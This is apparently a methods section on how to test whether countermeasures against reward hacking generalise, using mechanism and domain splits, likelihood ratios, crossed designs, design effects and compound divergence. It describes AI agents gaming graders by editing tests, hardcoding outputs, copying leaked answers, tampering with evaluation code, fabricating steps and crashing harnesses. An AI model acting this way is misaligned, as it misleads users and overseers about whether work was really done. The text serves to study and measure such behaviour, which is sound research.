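The same training usually fits several different rules the model might have learned, which is called *underspecification* in machine learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) explains that a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data but differ greatly in a new domain. Arbitrary choices in training can determine which of these models the developer gets.

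A test result is evidence against a rule the model might have learned only if a model following that rule would probably have got a different result. The axis of the split determines which rules would fail the test, so a good result is evidence against only those.

### Three rules that fit the same training

Suppose a developer penalises test edits in the four-file coding folder, and the model stops making them. The earlier discussion of leakage compared three lessons that such a penalty could teach. Stated as rules, they are:

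- The file rule: never edit a file that holds tests or expected answers.
- The harness rule: behave honestly in this harness.
- The task rule: do what the user asked, whatever the grader scores.

The table shows how three imagined models, each following one rule perfectly, would do on different splits. To pass, a model must rarely hack in a test where an unpenalised model hacks often.

| Split | Exploit available in the test | File rule | Harness rule | Task rule |
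|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface form | edit the tests for the railway-platform problem, same harness | passes | passes | passes |
| Severity | edit the tests for a program that calculates drug doses, same harness | passes | passes | passes |
| Mechanism | hardcode the outputs, same harness | fails | passes | passes |
| Detectability | hardcode the outputs in code that looks like a calculation, same harness | fails | passes | passes |
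| Domain | change the answer file of a medical quiz, new harness | passes | fails | passes |
| Mechanism and domain | copy the quiz answers without editing anything, new harness | fails | fails | passes |

A good result on the domain split can't stand in for one on the mechanism split, or the reverse. A model that follows the file rule passes the domain split and fails the mechanism split, while a model that follows the harness rule does the opposite. The axes therefore can't be ranked in a single order from easy to hard, with surface form at the bottom and domain or mechanism at the top. In such a ranking, a model that passes a harder test would also pass the easier ones.

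An axis's name also doesn't determine what a test rules out. For example, a domain split that kept the old harness would no longer catch the harness rule. The severity split keeps both the mechanism and the harness, so it rules out neither narrow rule here. It would catch a different rule, such as avoiding test edits only when little is at stake.

Real models don't follow one rule perfectly, but some come close. Ward and colleagues' penalty nearly eliminated always-passing tests on new programming problems but left hardcoding almost unchanged, which is roughly what the file rule predicts. For the harness rule, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites a finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that safety training on chat did not prevent misaligned behaviour when the model worked as an agent.

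### How much a clean result counts

The same argument works with numbers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers n independent trials with no harmful output, and compares how probable that result is under two hypotheses:

Λ₀ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Here q₁ is the chance that one trial elicits the bad behaviour if the model is unsafe, and q₀ is the same chance if the model is acceptably safe. The further Λ₀ falls below 1, the more the clean result favours the safe hypothesis.

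Suppose a model with the file rule would hardcode in 40 percent of attempts on the mechanism split, and a model with the task rule in 2 percent. Ten clean attempts give Λ₀ = (0.60/0.98)¹⁰, or about 0.0074, so they favour the task rule by about 135 to 1. On the domain split, a model with either rule would hardcode in 2 percent of attempts, so Λ₀ is exactly 1 and no number of clean attempts would help to decide between the rules.

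Kaur gives a less extreme case. One clean trial of a procedure that elicits harm from 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones is stronger evidence of safety than five clean trials of a procedure with rates of 90 and 85 percent. She also recommends measuring q₁ on a reference model known to have the bad behaviour. When testing a countermeasure, the natural reference is a model trained the same way without it. A model known to follow one of the narrow rules would be more informative, but the experimenter would have to train it deliberately.

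### A crossed design with invented numbers

A crossed design tests every combination of seen and new mechanisms with seen and new domains. The numbers in this example are invented. Before training with the countermeasure, the model hacks in 40 percent of episodes everywhere. Afterwards, it hacks at these rates, with the reduction from 40 percent in brackets:

| | Seen domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
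| Seen mechanism | 2% (95% lower) | 9% (77.5% lower) |
| New mechanism | 18% (55% lower) | 30% (25% lower) |

If each cell has the same number of episodes, the pooled rate is 14.75 percent, a reduction of 63 percent, which does not describe any of the four cells. A reader would probably take it to mean that the countermeasure removes most hacking on unfamiliar exploits, but it removes only a quarter when both the mechanism and the domain are new.

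The pooled figure also depends on how many episodes the experimenter ran in each cell. For the same model, the reduction would be 82 percent if 70 percent of the episodes came from the seen mechanism in the seen domain and 10 percent from each of the other cells. It would be 40 percent if 70 percent came from the cell where both mechanism and domain are new.

Pooling can make different failures look the same. A model that followed the file rule perfectly would score 2 percent in both cells of the top row and 40 percent in both cells of the bottom row. A model that followed the harness rule perfectly would score 2 percent in both cells of the left column and 40 percent in both cells of the right column. Both models have a pooled rate of 21 percent, but the first needs a countermeasure that covers more exploits, while the second needs training in more varied settings.

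The bottom-right cell has to be measured, because the other three don't determine it. A new mechanism adds 16 points to the hacking rate and a new domain adds 7, so simple addition predicts 25 percent when both are new. Alternatively, the countermeasure keeps 58 percent of its effect on a new mechanism and 82 percent in a new domain. Multiplying these predicts that it keeps about 47 percent when both change, which gives a hacking rate of 22 percent. The invented rate of 30 percent is higher than both predictions, but real rates could be above or below such predictions.

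Pooling the four cells gives one number, which is easier to act on and less noisy than the rate in any single cell. If the countermeasure worked about equally well in every cell, the pooled rate would be the better estimate, but the experimenter needs the separate cells to check that. A developer who then wants one number can weight the cells by how often each combination is likely to occur in use, and publish the weights.

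Gringras used a crossed design, though not to study reward hacking. He tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with direct prompts and with three scaffolds (programs that wrap a model and manage its calls), in 60,112 scored evaluations. In the pooled results, safety scores under two scaffolds were within 2 points of those under direct prompting. The third, map-reduce, which splits a question among several model calls and combines the answers, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points.

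On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on the same questions. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in outcomes, so a small average effect can hide large effects in opposite directions. Part of the cause was that map-reduce usually dropped the multiple-choice options before passing the question to the individual calls, which changed the measurement. Gringras found that his composite safety score had a reliability of 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, and argues against basing deployment decisions on the score.

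Ulurmak and Kurban computed no pooled effect across the 373 studies in their survey, because the benchmarks, threat models and judges differed too much for an average to mean anything.

### Material for a real crossed test

Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* has most of what a crossed test of a countermeasure would need. Its agents work in a sandbox with a shell, Python and files. Its tasks fall into four families: data pipelines, log forensics, performance optimization and reconstruction of data from several files. Each family has six steps that agents can do separately or as a chain.

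Thaman sorts exploits into six categories:

- leakage, such as copying answers from a metadata file that the grader left next to the logs;
- tampering with the code or state that the evaluation uses;
- sequence manipulation, such as inventing the output of a training step instead of running it;
- proxy gaming, such as submitting a nearly empty file that satisfies a shallow format check;
- special-casing the visible checks;
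- denial of evaluation, such as crashing the harness.

Six categories in four families make 24 cells. The published results give exploit rates by family, and shares of exploits by category, but not the two together. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that hacked most, had rates between 12.1 and 15.8 percent in the four families. The rates look similar, but the model could have been tampering in one family and fabricating steps in another. (The category shares themselves are uncertain. The main text puts leakage second at 24 percent, behind sequence manipulation at 31 percent, while a figure caption names tampering second at 19 percent. Only the first version fits the statement that the top two make up over half.)

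Thaman also tested ways of hardening the environment, which together cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent across all models and tasks. Restricting file access alone cut it by 36.9 percent. This restriction most obviously blocks leakage, but leakage accounts for only 24 percent of exploits, so the restriction probably reduced other categories too. A table of exploit categories by type of hardening would show which ones.

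The existing runs contain too few exploits to fill the 24 cells. The sample sizes and confidence intervals imply about 275 observations per model, which would give DeepSeek-R1-Zero about 38 exploits, or fewer than two per cell on average. A useful test would need far more episodes and a model that hacks much more often before the countermeasure. Thaman's harder task variants would help, since they raised every model's exploit rate, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rose to 22.3 percent.

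Training on the benchmark would also require two changes. Thaman's grader recomputes the answers outside the sandbox, so many exploits earn nothing. To create pressure to hack, the experimenter would have to reward passing the weaker visible checks. The experimenter would also have to drop denial of evaluation, which never earns credit because the harness treats a crash as a failure, leaving five categories and 20 cells for training.

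One workable split would be to penalise tampering and leakage in training in two of the four families, data pipelines and log forensics. Testing would then cover all four families and add two more categories, sequence manipulation and special-casing. Each quarter of the crossed design would contain four combinations of category and family.

### Why the number of types matters more than the number of episodes

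Thaman counts each separately scored step or chain as one independent observation when calculating confidence intervals. Steps from the same family share a design, so their results may be correlated and the intervals too narrow. The problem is worse when an experimenter tests a countermeasure on a few held-out exploit types with many episodes each.

Suppose there are 8 held-out types with 50 episodes each, or 400 episodes. If a countermeasure works on one episode of a type, it will probably work on others of that type, so the second episode adds less information than the first. The intra-type correlation ρ measures this. It is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between types. The design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys, converts it into lost information. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications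 to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for groups of m observations each:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 50 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 400 episodes give about as much information as 400 / 15.7 ≈ 25 independent ones. If the measured hacking rate is 18 percent, a 95 percent interval that ignores the correlation extends about 4 points either side, and one that accounts for it extends about 15.

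| Held-out types | Episodes per type | Total episodes | Design effect | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 15.7 | 25 |
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 30.7 | 26 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 300.7 | 27 |
| 16 | 50 | 800 | 15.7 | 51 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 3.7 | 108 |

With eight exploit types, the effective sample size can't exceed 8/0.3, or about 27, however many episodes are run. Spreading the original 400 episodes over 40 types quadruples the effective sample size without more compute, but it requires inventing 32 more types.

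Medical researchers face the same limit when they assign whole clusters of patients, such as clinics, to a treatment. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* shows by calculation that a trial with five clusters in each arm can't reach 80 percent power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation if the correlation within clusters exceeds 0.079, however many patients each cluster has.

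The value of 0.3 is a plausible assumption. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives typical correlations of 0.01 to 0.10 within a teaching site, and *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 among a model's repeated attempts at the same coding problem. Correlations within an exploit type should fall between these ranges, because the episodes share an exploit but not a problem. In EleutherAI's second djinn study, the overall exploit rate reached 61 percent, while two categories never passed 10 percent. If those were two of ten equally large types, the gap between them and the rest would alone put ρ at about 0.27.

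The standard remedy in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is the clustered standard error, which estimates the correlation within clusters from the data. On a reading test with several questions per passage, it was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary standard error. Miller (2024) recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. However, *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller's warning that clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters, with about 50 as the usual minimum. Hardly any split of exploits has that many held-out types.

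With so few types, reporting each type's result is probably the most honest presentation, and a simple sign test can accompany it. If the countermeasure had no effect, each type's hacking rate would be about as likely to rise as to fall, so the chance that all k types move in the same direction is 2/2ᵏ. That is 6 percent for five types and 3 percent for six, so with fewer than six types the test can't reach the usual 5 percent threshold, even if every type moves in the same direction. A single held-out source, as in Quan and colleagues' test of their reinforcement-learned detector, provides no information about variation between sources.

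The number of types also depends on how finely they are divided. Splitting eight types into 24 narrower ones makes the design look three times as large without adding any new kinds of exploit. Closely related types will also tend to succeed or fail together, so for this calculation the experimenter should count groups that are reasonably independent.

Having few types makes a result less precise only for claims about other exploits. A developer who wants to know how often the model uses these eight can ignore the differences between types, and 400 episodes then give a fairly precise answer. Claims about exploits that nobody has listed need more types, and even then the types are not a random sample.

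### A measure of distance between the two groups

Experimenters often call a split "hard" without saying how much the training and test sets differ. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli et al., 2019) proposes a way to measure this difference for questions in ordinary language. It divides each question into *atoms*, the basic elements, and *compounds*, the ways of combining them. "Who directed Inception?" contains the atom "directed" and the compound "Who directed [film]?". A good test of whether a model can recombine what it knows has the same atoms as the training set but different compounds.

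Exploits could fit the same scheme, with mechanisms and domains as atoms and each mechanism-domain pair as a compound. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) divides videos similarly, with 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes as atoms.

The measure relies on the Chernoff coefficient, which compares two lists of frequencies:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

Here pₖ is the share of item k in training and qₖ is its share in the test. The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they share no items, and the divergence is 1 − C_α. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms, which weights training and test equally. They set it to 0.1 for compounds, so whether a compound occurs in training matters much more than how often.

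Suppose the training set contains only test edits in coding, and the test set is split evenly between test edits in coding and hardcoding in a quiz. The Chernoff coefficient is 1^0.1 × 0.5^0.9, or 0.54, so the compound divergence is 0.46. If 1 percent of the training set were hardcoding in a quiz, the divergence would fall to 0.13, and at 10 percent it would be 0.04. This sensitivity to small amounts suits a test of held-out exploits, since a few stray examples in training can be enough to teach an exploit.

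Two splits can have the same compound divergence but different atom divergences. One split trains on test edits in both coding and quizzes and tests on hardcoding in both. The other trains on test edits in coding and hardcoding in quizzes, then tests on hardcoding in coding and test edits in quizzes. Both have a compound divergence of 1, because no pairing of mechanism and domain occurs in both training and testing. The first split has an atom divergence of 0.5 if mechanisms and domains are counted in one list, because the test mechanism never occurs in training. The second has an atom divergence of 0, because each mechanism and domain occurs equally often in training and testing. A good result on the second split would show that the countermeasure handles new pairings of familiar mechanisms and domains, which is a weaker claim than that it handles a new mechanism.

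Keysers and colleagues found that compound divergence predicted difficulty well in their own setting, where it explained 81 to 88 percent of the variation in accuracy. Three kinds of neural network answered more than 95 percent of questions correctly after a random split, but less than 20 percent on splits with a compound divergence of about 0.7 and an atom divergence of at most 0.02. However, a split by output length was harder than its compound divergence of 0.18 suggested, probably because longer outputs were difficult in themselves. Compound divergence covers only the features included in the coding.

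The main weakness of compound divergence for exploits is that the way they are coded determines the result. Keysers and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, and they generated their questions from formal rules, which supplied the atoms. Nobody generates exploits from an agreed grammar. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) had to redefine compounds to apply the measure to data not generated from such rules.

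The divergence of EleutherAI's second djinn split depends heavily on how the exploits are coded. Under EleutherAI's own names, the 14 training types and 10 test types don't overlap, so the divergence is 1, the maximum. Sorting the same problems into the five broad families described earlier gives a divergence of about 0.10 with α at 0.1, which makes the split look almost random.

The measure also treats all differences between types as equal, so a high value does not prove that a test was hard. Training on exploits that rewrite tests and testing on exploits that change expected answers gives a divergence of 1 if those count as two types, and so does training on the first kind and testing on flattery. The measure is most useful for comparing splits that use the same labels, or for showing how a split looks at two or three levels of granularity.

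### The objection that only a fully mixed test counts

One could object that in deployment, users bring new tasks in new software with new ways to cheat, so a test that changes only the mechanism or only the domain represents a situation that never occurs. On this view, the experimenter should measure only the case where everything is new.

The objection is right about the most important claim, that a countermeasure will hold up on unfamiliar work. A developer who makes that claim needs a result from the mixed split, because good results on separate axes don't establish that the countermeasure will work when both change. In the table of rules, the mixed split is the only one that both narrow rules fail, and in the crossed design, the results in the other three cells didn't predict the fourth.

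The file rule and the harness rule both fail a mixed test, so the developer would still have to run the single-axis tests to learn whether to widen the monitor's coverage or vary the harness. A mixed test is also more likely to be uninformative, because even an unpenalised model may rarely hack when the task, tools and exploit are all unfamiliar.

A good result on a mixed test, where both the exploits and the tasks change, covers only one such change, and deployment will bring different exploits and tasks. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on one distribution of inputs sets no upper limit on harm under another without an assumption that links them. The bad cases could be very rare in the test and common in use. Several mixed tests with different domains and exploits make the assumption more plausible, but they need many more environments than one crossed design.

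Some deployments change only part of the training setup. A company that trains a coding agent and uses it on its own repositories keeps the domain, the tools and much of the harness, but it can't keep the list of exploits fixed, because the agent may find new ones. For that company, a mechanism split inside its own harness is close to the real situation, and the harness rule would be good enough until somebody changes the harness.
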